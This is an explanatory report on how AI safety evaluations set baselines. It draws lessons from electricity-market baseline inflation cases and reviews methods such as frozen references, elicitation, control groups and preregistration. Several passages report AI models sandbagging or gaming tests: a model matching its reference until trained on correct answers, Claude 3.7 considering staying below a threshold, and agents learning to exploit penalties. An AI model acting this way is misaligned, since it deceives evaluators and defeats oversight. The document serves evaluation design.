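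Falling below the baseline value is harmful but not necessarily catastrophic, since a robot could do so by knocking over one vase. The paper therefore adds a second reference point, the orthogonal value V⊥, which is the value of a very simple future that has nothing to do with human preferences. In the computer game Minecraft, this might be a world of randomly arranged blocks in place of a city that players have built. Performance is catastrophic to degree η, between 0 and 1, if

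V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

In the paper's numerical example, V⊥ is 0 and V∅ is about 7.8. Of this, 4.1 comes from the good state the world is already in, and 3.7 from the improvements that people would go on to make. An agent that froze this world would achieve only 4.1, which is catastrophic to degree 0.47. A starting-state penalty for the same agent would be zero, because the world would never differ from its starting state.

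Marklund and colleagues use the definition for theory and don't propose training agents on it. Calculating V∅ would require knowing the designer's real preferences, and side-effect penalties exist largely because those preferences are so hard to write down.

The comparison starts from the world as it is when the new agent becomes available, so an earlier system's actions can change the baseline value, V∅, even though the new agent's own actions can't. If a first agent has already reduced the value of the future from 7.8 to 5, the baseline value for a second agent is 5, and the second agent can pass without repairing any of the damage.

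Not deploying the agent is also a different condition from deploying an agent that does nothing. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. For example, if people stop checking for faults because they think an agent is doing it, an idle agent leaves them worse off than no agent would.

### Which lessons apply to evaluation

The agents in these experiments offset and interfere because they are trained on the penalty, across 10,000 attempts in Krakovna and colleagues' case. A language model in a safety test is usually not rewarded for a smaller measured difference, so these results are not evidence that it would behave in the same way. They become more relevant if a developer trains a model on the measured difference, or keeps adjusting the model until the difference is small.

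A baseline that works badly in training can therefore work well in a test. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) uses the inaction baseline to score agents in a simulated world of cells that grow and die by simple rules. The agents earn points for creating or removing certain patterns, and the test measures how much they disturb the others. A program runs a copy of the same level without the agent for the same number of steps. It then samples 1,000 further states from each run and compares how often each type of cell appears in each place. Using many states instead of one makes the score less sensitive to small causes with large effects, though two runs without an agent can still differ a little by chance.

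The copy branches off before the agent's first action, so the agent can't influence it. Wainwright and Eckersley say the measure should be used only for testing, since an agent trained on it would learn the test instead of learning to avoid damage in general.

The starting point of the comparison matters even if the system isn't optimising anything. Suppose a coding agent launches a program that slowly deletes files, and an evaluator then compares the next hour with and without further actions by the agent. The files disappear in both cases, so the evaluator finds no difference. The evaluator would see the damage if the comparison started before the agent launched the program.

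The stepwise penalty has one advantage over the rolling baselines in company policies, which can let small increases accumulate. Its penalties add up, so an agent that makes ten small changes is penalized for all ten.

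## Do people inflate a baseline when they are paid against it?

An agent trained on a side-effect penalty learns to exploit the baseline because that raises its score. People paid against a baseline can have a similar incentive, and the best-documented cases come from electricity markets.

When demand for power gets close to what a grid can supply, it can be cheaper to pay customers to use less than to run another power station. This is called demand response. The grid operator can meter what a customer uses during a shortage, but it can't observe what the customer would have used without the payment. It estimates this from the customer's past use, and the estimate is the baseline:

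payment = price × (baseline − metered use)

A customer can earn more by using less during the shortage, or by using more while the operator is measuring the baseline.

### Calculating the usual load

Most methods average a customer's electricity use over recent days, leaving out days when the operator paid for a reduction. PJM, whose grid includes Philadelphia and Baltimore, takes the five most recent weekdays without a paid reduction and averages the four with the highest use (Chen and Kleit, 2016, *Money for Nothing*).

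The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity markets in the US. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against a paper mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, describes how New England's programme worked in 2007. The operator set a new customer's baseline from its average use in each hour over its first five business days. It then updated the baseline daily with new meter readings, except on days when it had accepted the customer's offer to cut its use.

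Skipping those days makes sense because, if they counted, a customer who really used less would lower its own baseline and earn less next time. But the rule also allowed a customer to freeze its baseline indefinitely by getting an offer accepted every day.

Consider a mill that needs 30 MW, makes 20 MW with its own generator and normally draws the other 10 MW from the grid.

1. During the five baseline days, the mill switches its generator off and draws 30 MW from the grid. The operator records a baseline of 30 MW.
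2. The mill switches the generator back on and draws 10 MW again, as it always has.
3. Every day, it offers to cut its use by 20 MW at the lowest price allowed. The operator accepts, pays for 20 MW and leaves the baseline at 30 MW.

The programme ran for 11 hours a day. At $80 per megawatt-hour, the mill would earn 20 × 11 × 80 = $17,600 a day for changing nothing. If it bought power at the same price, the extra 20 MW would also have cost it $17,600 on each of the five baseline days, minus the fuel it saved, so it would recover its costs after at most five days of payments.

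### The paper mills and the stadium

Rumford Paper, in Maine, inflated its baseline in a programme that paid it for drawing less power from the grid. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against Rumford's consultant, Competitive Energy Services (CES), finds that CES proposed the plan. Rumford usually drew 5 to 10 MW from the grid. During the baseline days in July 2007, it turned its generator down just before 7 am, drew 30 to 45 MW, and returned to normal at 6 pm, when the programme's hours ended. CES's managing member, Richard Silkman, expected the extra power to cost about $120,000 and told Rumford it could earn this back within a week. The grid operator paid $36,193 for the first day alone. CES acknowledged that it had not expected Rumford to reduce its energy use.

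Lincoln used the same method on a smaller scale. It turned a generator down by about 3 MW during the baseline hours, so it drew about 19 MW from the grid instead of about 16. This cost it roughly $10,000. It then ran the generator normally and offered reductions on almost every working day for six months. FERC found that Lincoln received $379,016 for reductions it never made.

Lincoln did not deny turning the generator down. It argued that nobody had told it how to set a baseline, and that the generator was unreliable. It also claimed that the generator reduced demand on the grid every day, so the right baseline was the mill's electricity use without it. That baseline would be reasonable for measuring the generator's total contribution, but the programme paid for reductions from what a customer would otherwise have used, and Lincoln would have run the generator anyway. The timing is also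 strong evidence against Lincoln, because it turned the generator down only in the hours that counted towards the baseline.

In the third case, PJM allowed companies to use a different baseline, which compared a customer's use during an emergency with its use in the two hours before. One day in September 2010, PJM declared an emergency that would start two hours later. Just afterward, witnesses in Baltimore saw the lights come on at the Camden Yards baseball stadium, though the Orioles weren't playing there that day. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), stadium staff testified that Enerwise, the company that managed the stadium's participation, had told them to "turn on everything" they could before such events.

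| Company | Money to give back | Penalty | Response to FERC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumford | About $2.8 million | $10 million | Settled without admitting or denying a violation |
| CES | $166,841 | $7.5 million | Disputed the findings |
| Lincoln | $379,016 | $5 million | Disputed the findings |
| Enerwise | $20,726 | $780,000 | Settled without admitting or denying a violation |

Enerwise also agreed to spend $500,000 on better metering and controls. The $20,726 it gave back was profit from promising the output of two stadium generators that couldn't reliably run together, and was unrelated to the lights. PJM noticed the stadium's odd consumption in 2010, before paying anyone for it.

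Lincoln and CES did not pay, so in December 2013 FERC asked a federal court in Massachusetts to enforce the penalties. In 2016, a judge refused the companies' request to dismiss the cases but did not decide whether they had committed fraud.

### How common is it?

These cases are known because someone noticed them, so they can't show how often customers inflate their baselines. Chen and Kleit looked for signs of inflation among 71 participants around Philadelphia between January 2010 and August 2011. The participants' average baseline rose by 15%, while peak demand in the area rose by only 1–2%.

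Some of that increase arose because many small participants left during the first winter, which would raise the average even if nobody's baseline changed. When Chen and Kleit compared each participant only with itself over time, baselines still rose with experience in the programme, but about a tenth as fast as in the comparison between participants. For a participant with 900 hours of experience, roughly the average, the increase would be about 0.8 MW, or 7% of the average baseline.

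They also had no data on what participants used outside the paid hours, so they couldn't tell whether anyone raised consumption on purpose. A customer can inflate its baseline even without using extra power. In one of their examples, a factory uses 100 MW on Mondays and Tuesdays and 60 MW the rest of the week. If it offers reductions only from Wednesday to Friday, its baseline comes from the busy days, and it gets paid for a 40 MW reduction just for following its normal schedule.

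A change in the weather creates a similar opportunity. After a hot spell ends, a customer's baseline still reflects heavy air conditioning, though electricity is now cheap and a reduction is worth little to the grid. Chen and Kleit found that experienced participants were more inclined to offer reductions on such days. This is better evidence of gaming than a rising baseline is, because a customer responding to prices would prefer hot days, when electricity is expensive.

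A randomised trial can measure the overpayment directly, because its control group provides a baseline that the paid customers can't move. Wolak (2006), in *Residential Customer Response to Real-time Pricing*, analysed a trial with 123 households in Anaheim, California. The utility offered some of them rebates for using less electricity at peak times on days it declared critical. On those days, the households offered rebates used 12% less at peak times than the control group. But the utility paid rebates on almost seven times the reduction that Wolak estimated the critical days had caused.

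Wolak attributes this to a method that set the reference level too high, so the utility could overpay even honest households. The paid households also seem to have changed their behaviour, since much of the estimated reduction was a drop from the higher amount they used on ordinary days. However, they didn't use significantly more than the control group on the day before a critical day, so they probably weren't responding to specific warnings. The trial is strong evidence that the utility overpaid, but weaker evidence that households deliberately inflated their baselines.

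### When inflating the baseline pays

Ellman and Xiao (2021), in *Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines With Uncertain Event Schedules*, cite the Anaheim trial as evidence that customers may manipulate baselines, and calculate when it is worth doing. If the baseline is the average of the last N ordinary days, using one more kilowatt-hour today raises it by 1/N. The expected gain is

gain = (M / N) × rebate − cost

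where M is the expected number of future shortages for which today will count towards the baseline. The cost is whatever the customer pays to use the extra kilowatt-hour.

Suppose the rebate is $3 per kilowatt-hour and N is 5. If each day has a 2% chance of a shortage, M is about 0.1, and an extra kilowatt-hour today brings in about 6 cents in future rebates. It is therefore worth charging a home battery if that wastes 2 cents' worth of power, but not worth leaving appliances on at a cost of 20 cents. If a heatwave gives each of the next two days a 50% chance of a shortage, M rises to about 1 and the extra rebates rise to about 60 cents, so leaving the appliances on becomes worthwhile too.

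In Ellman and Xiao's simulations of a programme like one in New York, a customer who could inflate the baseline made the same real reductions as one who couldn't, but earned 63% more profit. The utility paid 50% more for each kilowatt-hour actually saved. When the customer could predict shortages better, the utility paid 70% more.

### The ratchet effect

Economists have studied the same incentive at work, where a good result this year often means a higher target next year. Martin Weitzman analysed this in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). In his model, a worker earns a bonus of w for each unit of output y above a target B, and the employer updates the target every year:

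Bₜ₊₁ = Bₜ + δ + λ(yₜ − Bₜ)

Here δ is an increase that happens regardless of performance, and λ is the share of any excess that the employer adds to the next target. The target is a rolling baseline that the worker can hold down by producing less.

One more unit of output earns the worker w this year. But it raises next year's target by λ, the following year's by λ(1 − λ), and so on, and the worker loses bonus each time. If the worker discounts future income at a rate of r a year, these losses are worth wλ / (r + λ) today. What remains of the bonus is

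w × r / (r + λ)

If λ is 0.5 and r is 0.1, a $10 bonus motivates the worker only as much as a $1.67 bonus would with a fixed target. Patient workers hold back the most, because their small r makes future losses matter more. A worker who plans to leave at the end of the year has no reason to hold back.

A mill that inflates its baseline similarly gives up money now for an easier comparison later. New England's operator had never let accepted days lower a customer's baseline. This removed the ratchet for customers who made genuine reductions, but it also protected inflated baselines.

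### Remedies and their costs

New England's first remedy was to raise the minimum price at which customers could offer reductions. The minimum rose from $50 to $121 per megawatt-hour in February 2008, so that the operator would accept fewer offers and update baselines more often. FERC records that Lincoln's last accepted offer came four days before the new minimum applied. This remedy was quicker than redesigning the baseline, which the operator thought could take from several months to more than a year. But the higher minimum shut out customers who could have made real reductions for between $50 and $121.

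When a baseline averages over more days, inflating any one day raises it less, but that day also stays in the baseline for longer and affects more payments. If every day has the same chance p of a shortage, M is about Np / (1 − p) for most of the season, so N cancels out of M / N and a longer window makes no difference. In simulations with more realistic probabilities, Ellman and Xiao found that longer windows generally reduced inflation, but not consistently. Averaging all the days in the window, instead of only the half with the highest use, also reduced inflation.

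Long windows can also include days that no longer resemble the present. Chen and Kleit report that New England set no limit on how old the baseline days could be, so some participants kept a baseline from a few busy summer days for almost the whole year. PJM avoids this by looking back no more than 45 days.

Operators can also make it harder for customers to know when their use will count toward their baseline. Rumford and Lincoln knew which five days would set their baselines, and the stadium had two hours' warning. But the New York simulations suggest that uncertainty doesn't stop cheap ways of inflating a baseline, such as charging a battery. Operators also can't drop the warning, because many customers need an hour or two to reduce their use.

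A utility can also charge customers who use more than their baseline during a shortage. Ellman and Xiao found that this could help or hurt, because it strengthens both the incentive to cut use and the incentive to inflate the baseline. In one pair of simulations, the charge lowered the utility's cost per kilowatt-hour actually saved from $5.20 to $4.40. In another, where batteries wasted more power, it raised the cost from $3.00 to $4.40.

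A utility can address the problem more directly by comparing paid customers with a group that isn't offered rebates. In Anaheim, this comparison revealed an overpayment that the households' own baselines had hidden. But some customers have to go without rebates, and because the comparison gives only a group average, a utility can use it to judge a whole programme but not to work out what one household saved. A large paper mill may also have no close match. Researchers have also proposed letting customers declare their own baselines. The operator would leave some customers out of each event and fine them if their use differed from what they had declared, but the grid would lose the reductions those customers would have made.

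The operator could also drop the baseline and charge everyone more when power is scarce. A mill that switched its generator off would then only raise its own bill. But customers who can't reduce their use would also pay more, whereas a rebate programme without penalties leaves them no worse off.

### Companies are closer to this case than models are

The mills had a clear financial incentive and understood the rule. Lincoln even checked with the company that had enrolled it to confirm that accepted offers would freeze its baseline. An AI model may not know which of its answers will set a baseline, how evaluators will use the result, or whether it has anything to gain. These cases therefore don't show how likely a model is to sandbag when it hasn't been told what a high score would lead to.

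FERC could also establish intent more easily, because it had emails, sworn testimony and meter readings from before, during and after the baseline days. Evaluators may have no reliable record of a model's reasons or of its performance before the first test.

AI developers resemble the mills more closely. They know the thresholds in their own safety policies, choose or measure many of the baselines, and can lose money if a model fails. FERC could check Lincoln's baseline against the grid operator's meter readings, but outsiders often depend on the AI developer for the equivalent data.

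## How can a baseline be fixed independently of the tested system?

Evaluators need a baseline that neither the model, its developer nor the spread of AI can change unnoticed. Seven methods come close to providing one, but each prevents some changes and not others, so evaluators usually need more than one method.

Official guidance is recent and incomplete. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the EU, published *Best Practice* (2026). It covers automatically graded tests, mostly of what models can do, and leaves out uplift studies and tests of how models tend to behave. It builds on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft by the US standards agency NIST that was open for comment until the end of March. NIST did not ask for comments on its separate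 draft about uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), until 24 November. The guidance is therefore most developed for tests with an answer key, where the baseline is least likely to move.

### Freezing the baseline at a stated date

Evaluators can choose a date, list the tools and models that existed then, and compare every later model with them. New releases can't change this baseline unless someone rewrites the rule. The dated thresholds in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies work the same way.

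Evaluators who later change the tasks or the grading have to measure the baseline again, so they need to keep more than its score. The International Network recommends keeping complete logs of each run, including the model's inputs and outputs. Evaluators should also record the model version, the exact version of the code, all the settings, and which provider ran the model. Two providers can offer the same model with noticeably different abilities, for example if one compresses it more. A model's answers vary between runs even at the setting meant to remove randomness, so a baseline should average several runs. If the baseline model exists only on its developer's servers, evaluators depend on the developer to keep it available.

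It's harder to keep a human baseline fixed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, cites an Anthropic study whose control group could use "2023 level online resources". Today's internet is different because search engines include AI and many pages contain AI-written text. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests blocking the control group from certain search engines and websites. Hong and colleagues did this with firewalls in their laboratory trial, so the method is practical, at least for a few weeks. But a firewall can't remove what participants learned from AI before the study.

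A frozen baseline also becomes less relevant as the world changes. Suppose 10% of novices could complete a dangerous procedure with the tools of 2021. A better laboratory kit, unrelated to AI, then raises this to 25%, and a new model raises it to 30%. Success has risen by 20 percentage points since 2021, but the model contributed only 5. Evaluators can separate the two effects by adding a third group that uses today's tools without AI, if they have the resources for extra participants.

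### Running a reference model beside the new one

Evaluators can keep an earlier model unchanged and test it alongside the new one, using the same questions and graders. The new model then can't affect the baseline, and unusually hard questions lower both scores.

AI companies already compare new models with existing ones. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes two ways this comparison can show that a new model's risk is acceptable. The new model may be broadly less capable than a model that developers considered safe without safeguards, or it may be about as capable as a model with effective safeguards and will have similar ones. This mostly helps with models behind the frontier, since a model more capable than all its predecessors has no suitable reference.

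Treating both models equally can be difficult because a prompt that suits one may work badly on the other. The International Network therefore recommends always grading them in the same way, but not necessarily using the same prompts. If evaluators want to know what each model can do, they should put equal effort into eliciting each one's best performance. Otherwise a developer might spend two weeks getting an old model to 60% and two days getting a new one to 58%, and conclude that the new model is weaker, when two weeks of work might have brought it to 70%.

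### The EU's conditions for a reference model

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to comply with the AI Act, includes this method. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lets a developer do less work on a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The developer has to show this separately for each type of risk, so it could be allowed to do less work on hacking risks but not on biological weapons risks.

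The reference model must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the EU published the chapter in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment. In the second case, the developer must have found its risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
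3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

1. The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on good lightweight benchmarks of both general and dangerous abilities. The developer may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
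3. The developer knows of no other difference that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement error. Suppose the reference model scores 62% and the new one 61%, each with a margin of error of 3 points. The margin of error for the difference is about 4.2 points (√(3² + 3²)), so the new model could really be about 3 points ahead. To be confident that the new model is no more capable, the developer would want it to score at least 4.2 points lower.

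If a model qualifies, its developer doesn't have to find independent external evaluators, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), or publish summaries of its safety reports, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A speaker in the recorded talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of Anthropic releasing a large model, Opus, together with the smaller Sonnet and Haiku. If Anthropic shows that Opus is safe and gives the smaller models similar safeguards, it has little left to do for them.

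The conditions seem to prevent small increases in risk from accumulating. If a developer skips parts of the assessment because a model resembles the reference, that model has not completed the full process, so it apparently can't become the reference for the next model. Ten models, each slightly riskier than the last, would all have to match the one the developer fully assessed.

But any model released before July 2025 with no known problem also meets the first condition, even if nobody assessed it to the Code's standard. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the missing work. During that time, the developer can still rely on a comparison that is no longer valid for the newer model.

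Sandbagging is a more serious problem, because a model that hides its ability on the lightweight benchmarks would score no higher than the reference and could avoid the closer tests that might expose it. The Code partly guards against this by requiring elicitation methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging. But in the auditing game, Cedar matched its reference model convincingly until the evaluators trained it on correct answers.

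For these comparisons, the Code defines a "model" as a single version. This matters because developers can change a product after testing it. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a software update months later.

### Taking the reference from elsewhere

A reference model may share its developer's mistakes, so evaluators can instead compare the tested model with verified answers, human experts or a model from an unconnected developer.

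A model can't change the correct answer to a chemistry question, but it may have seen the answer in training. For this reason, NIST launched a testing programme in July that keeps its questions secret. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* explains that outside experts can submit original datasets, and that NIST runs models on them in a closed environment and scores every model the same way. The first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, for models that handle both images and text.

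Scale AI, which makes data and tests for AI, has built a similar benchmark with NIST for chemistry that could be useful or dangerous. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that experts chose the benchmark's 600 questions and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally about 50% accurate, while the best reached roughly 67%. These scores are absolute, so to measure uplift, evaluators would also have to know how well novices answer with and without a model.

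Verified answers don't show whether a model got a question wrong because of sandbagging or ignorance. Questions are also hard to keep secret, because evaluators who test a model on its developer's servers have to send the questions there.

Human experts can provide a baseline for tasks without an answer key, as long as they don't use AI themselves. The International Network adds that human baselines should be statistically robust, which takes more experts than many evaluators can afford. Suppose experts average 60% on a test, and individual scores typically differ from that average by about 15 points. With five experts, the 95% margin of error is about 19 points, so a model that scores 70% might be better or worse than the typical expert. With 50 experts, the margin falls to about 4 points.

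Experts can also estimate a baseline that nobody can measure, such as how often attackers would succeed without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* bases its estimates on historical rates and then has experts review them, but reviewers might agree with whatever they see. To check for this, the researchers falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for those 3. This precaution takes little effort, and other evaluators could copy it.

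A separately built model helps when there is no answer key and experts are too expensive. Chen and colleagues compare systems with each other for a similar reason. But two models from unconnected developers may have learned from the same websites. If both repeat the same false claim, evaluators will find no difference between them.

### Using the best performance anyone can elicit

Instead of a model's default score, evaluators can use the highest score that any method brings out:

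B = max(S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ)

Each S is the model's score under one method, such as better prompts, added tools or further training. If at least one method works, a model that can answer 80% of the questions but scores 50% by default no longer sets its own baseline. Taylor and colleagues showed that training on correct demonstrations can recover hidden ability in models built to sandbag.

METR proposed a detailed procedure for this in 2024. Evaluators first practise on a separate set of tasks, where they fix as many of the model's problems as they can. They then run the real test and sort the remaining failures into three groups:

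- Spurious failures have little to do with ability. The model may refuse to help, or a bug may cut off its instructions. Evaluators fix these or count the task as a success.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. Evaluators count these as failures if they have made a serious effort to fix them during practice.
- Trade-offs have an easy fix that might cause problems on other tasks. For example, a model may check its work so carefully that it runs out of time. Evaluators can fix these during the test or treat them in the same way as real failures.

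If a model completes 50 of 100 tasks, refuses 20 and really fails at 30, its score is 70%, because refusals count as successes. An outsider can read the transcripts of the failed tasks and check how the evaluators classified them. METR recommends testing whether the whole procedure gives sensible results by trying it on a familiar reference model and on a model that shows its ability only when given a password.

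METR had not yet used the procedure for a full evaluation when it published it, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". Researchers have tested individual elicitation methods much more thoroughly than the procedure for combining them.

Choosing the highest score can make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose a model's true ability is 50%, and evaluators try 500 prompts that don't affect its performance on the same 100 questions. If the scores vary independently by chance, the best prompt will score about 65%, but it would score only about 50% on new questions. The International Network says that tuning on the data used for the final result is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests exploring with 2 to 5 questions, then using 70–80% of the questions to choose the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only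 for the final score.

The opposite error is more dangerous, because even the highest score shows only that the model can do *at least* that well. The European Commission requires developers to at least match the elicitation skills of the relevant attackers and the tools that people are likely to use with the model. METR also recommends asking a second team to beat the first team's result. If a skilled team with plenty of time can't do so, the estimate is probably close to the model's limit, unless the model resists every method that either team tried.

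### Adding an absolute limit

A difference can be zero because both results are good or because both are bad. Evaluators can tell these apart if they also limit the result itself:

Y − B ≤ t and Y ≤ L

Here L is the highest acceptable level. The model that gave false answers to 30 of 100 questions both with and without pressure to lie has a difference of zero between the two conditions, but it fails if L is 10% because its rate of false answers is 30%. Evaluators can't tell from the limit whether the model was lying or mistaken, but the limit does stop them from treating the model as reliable.

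An absolute limit also stops small increases from accumulating. With a limit 25% above the starting level, the company whose releases each added 4% would fail at its sixth release.

However, a limit on dangerous ability doesn't catch sandbagging. If the limit is 60%, a model that lowers its score from 80% to 50% in both conditions stays under the limit and shows no difference between the conditions. Evaluators have to apply the limit to the model's best elicited score rather than its default score.

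Developers can make risk levels more informative by reporting them before and after safeguards are added. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that other industries already distinguish inherent risk, which exists before safeguards, from residual risk, which remains afterwards. If a model gives dangerous help in 40% of tests without safeguards and 2% with them, the 2% describes ordinary use, while the 40% is closer to what an attacker would get by removing the safeguards. A model whose rate fell from 3% to 2% would look just as safe with safeguards but pose much less danger if they failed.

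*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) surveyed companies' safety reports and found that they rarely contained both pre- and post-mitigation results. Anthropic's Risk Reports are a step towards this method but set no numerical limit. Such a limit is difficult to justify because test results don't translate directly into the probability of a catastrophe. A limit is easier to set for something evaluators can count, such as the share of novices who complete a procedure.

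### Running a control group at the same time

In an uplift study, researchers can give the AI group and the control group the same fixed tasks during the same weeks and check whether participants follow the rules. A new search engine or a better textbook should then help both groups about equally.

Assigning fixed tasks prevents participants from withholding the work AI would help with most, a problem that distorted METR's developer study. METR has planned fixed tasks, among other changes, for its own research. But participants then no longer do the work they would normally choose, so the results may be less representative of their real jobs.

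*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines, including monitoring compliance and using one fixed version of the model throughout. If the developer updates the model during the trial, researchers won't know which version produced the result.

It also recommends that researchers account for how participants influence one another. If colleagues share what they learn from AI, researchers should assign whole teams instead of individuals. This protects the control group but makes the study less precise. Suppose there are 200 people in 20 teams of 10, and team members' results have a correlation of 0.2. The study then gives about as much information as a study of 71 independent people, because 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) is about 71.

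Participants assigned to work without AI can also use it after hours. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that a drug trial's control group usually can't get the drug elsewhere, whereas anyone can open a commercial AI tool at home. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends observing participants directly while they work, both for safety and to collect data. It estimates that getting ethical approval, running the experiments and interpreting the results could take weeks to months. By then, the developer may have released a better model.

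Hong and colleagues have shown that researchers can run a trial with fixed tasks and strict monitoring, but even such a trial can't recreate a world in which AI never spread.

### Letting outsiders set the rule first

All these methods leave choices to whoever runs the test, and a developer may prefer the choice that makes its model look better. Suppose the developer can choose among five defensible baselines, and a risky model has a 20% chance of passing against each. If the chances are independent, the model has a 67% chance of passing against at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). Real baselines overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the developer still benefits from choosing after seeing the results.

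An outside body can write down the baseline, the tolerance, the rules for excluding data and what decision will follow from the results before anyone tests the model. The evaluators then follow this plan and explain any changes to it. The International Network recommends a version of this called preregistration, in which evaluators approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start setting up the model.

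The plan should also specify which error matters more. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new claims, instead of the usual 0.05. This stricter level makes sense for a company that claims its product helps people, but in a safety test it makes it easier to report that a model has no significant effect. A better safety rule would require the upper end of the confidence interval to be below the limit.

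Evaluators may have to hide the rule from the model, since Claude 3.7 considered staying below a threshold that it had read about during a biology test. If evaluators publish their plans in advance, later models could learn them in training. Evaluators could instead leave a sealed copy with a third party until the test is over.

The Future of Life Institute notes that the EU Code requires developers to give outside evaluators access to a model's reasoning, internal activity and the versions with the fewest safeguards. But the European Commission lets each developer define its own criteria for acceptable risk. Outsiders have therefore tested models and reviewed companies' conclusions, as METR did for Anthropic, but binding rules that outsiders set in advance are still mostly a proposal.

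Outsiders can also choose a bad baseline, and a fixed plan would then commit everyone to it. Outsiders may depend on the developer for access or money, so they need enough independence to report a result the developer dislikes.

### Reporting a decision when the baseline is uncertain

Even with these precautions, evaluators may not know the baseline exactly, but they can still report how large an error in it would change the decision.

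Suppose 30% of people who use a model complete a dangerous procedure, compared with 18% of the controls. The developer must add safeguards if the uplift exceeds 15 points. The measured uplift is 12 points, so the model passes. But if a share q of the controls used the model as effectively as the treated group, the true uplift is 12 / (1 − q) points.

| Share of controls (q) | Success rate without AI | True uplift | Safeguards required? |
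|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 12 points | No |
| 10% | 16.7% | 13.3 points | No |
| 20% | 15% | 15 points | No, but exactly at the limit |
| 30% | 12.9% | 17.1 points | Yes |
| 40% | 10% | 20 points | Yes |

The verdict reverses if q, the share of controls who used the model, is above 20%. If those controls got only half the usual benefit, q would have to be above 40% to reverse it.

Evaluators can compare this figure with what they know about the controls. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of the 76 controls admitted using AI and 7 gave no answer. If all 11 had done as well as the treated group, q would be 14.5%. With the same q here, the true uplift would be 14 points, and the model would still pass. It would fail only if at least five of the controls who said they never used AI were lying.

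Evaluators could also build this uncertainty into the rule. If they can rule out only values of q above some maximum, they should compare the measured uplift with

15 × (1 − maximum q)

The model passes if q could be as high as 10%, which sets the limit at 13.5 points, but fails if q could be as high as 25%, which lowers the limit to 11.25 points.

The study has other sources of error besides contamination. With 200 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift is about 4 to 20 percentage points, so the study couldn't rule out an uplift above 15 points even if every control participant followed the rules. Lowering the top of the interval to 15 would require about 1,530 people in each group. The model may also have performed below its full ability. If better elicitation raised the treated group's success rate from 30% to 34%, the uplift would be 16 points.

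An honest report of the first result might read: "The measured uplift is 12 percentage points, and 30% of people with the model succeeded. The model passes only if fewer than about one in five people in the control group used it effectively. We found evidence that one in 20 did and can't rule out one in seven. Random variation alone could put the true uplift above the limit." This gives readers the success rate with the model, the uplift and the assumption on which the decision depends.

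The developer then has to decide what to do if the result is too uncertain to count as a clear pass. If missing a dangerous model would be 20 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, the developer should add safeguards whenever the chance that the uplift exceeds 15 points is above 5%. The developer should choose this ratio before the test, or have an outsider choose it, because it is easy to adjust once the result is known.

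The right combination of methods depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Methods that protect it | Tried or proposed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own default behaviour | The best elicited score, with an absolute limit | Researchers have tried the elicitation methods, but METR's full procedure was only a proposal when published | No method brings out the hidden ability |
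| An earlier model | A frozen copy that evaluators run beside the new model with equal effort | Common in industry and part of the EU Code | The earlier model was never safe, or the new one imitates it |
| A competitor's model | Tests of both models by the same outsiders, with an absolute limit on risk | Outsiders already compare abilities, but a binding limit is a proposal | The competitor's safeguards remain secret |
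| People without AI | Controls who do fixed tasks under supervision, with tools from a stated date | Tried by Hong and colleagues | AI has already changed what the controls know and can do |
| A past rate of progress | Fixed years, stored data and a rule set by outsiders | Companies use fixed years and METR has reviewed one company's data, but a rule set by outsiders is a proposal | AI had already sped up research in those years |
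| A world in which the system did nothing | A copy of the simulation from before the system's first action, or a control group outside simulations | Tried in both settings | Nobody can run a second copy of a whole company or country |
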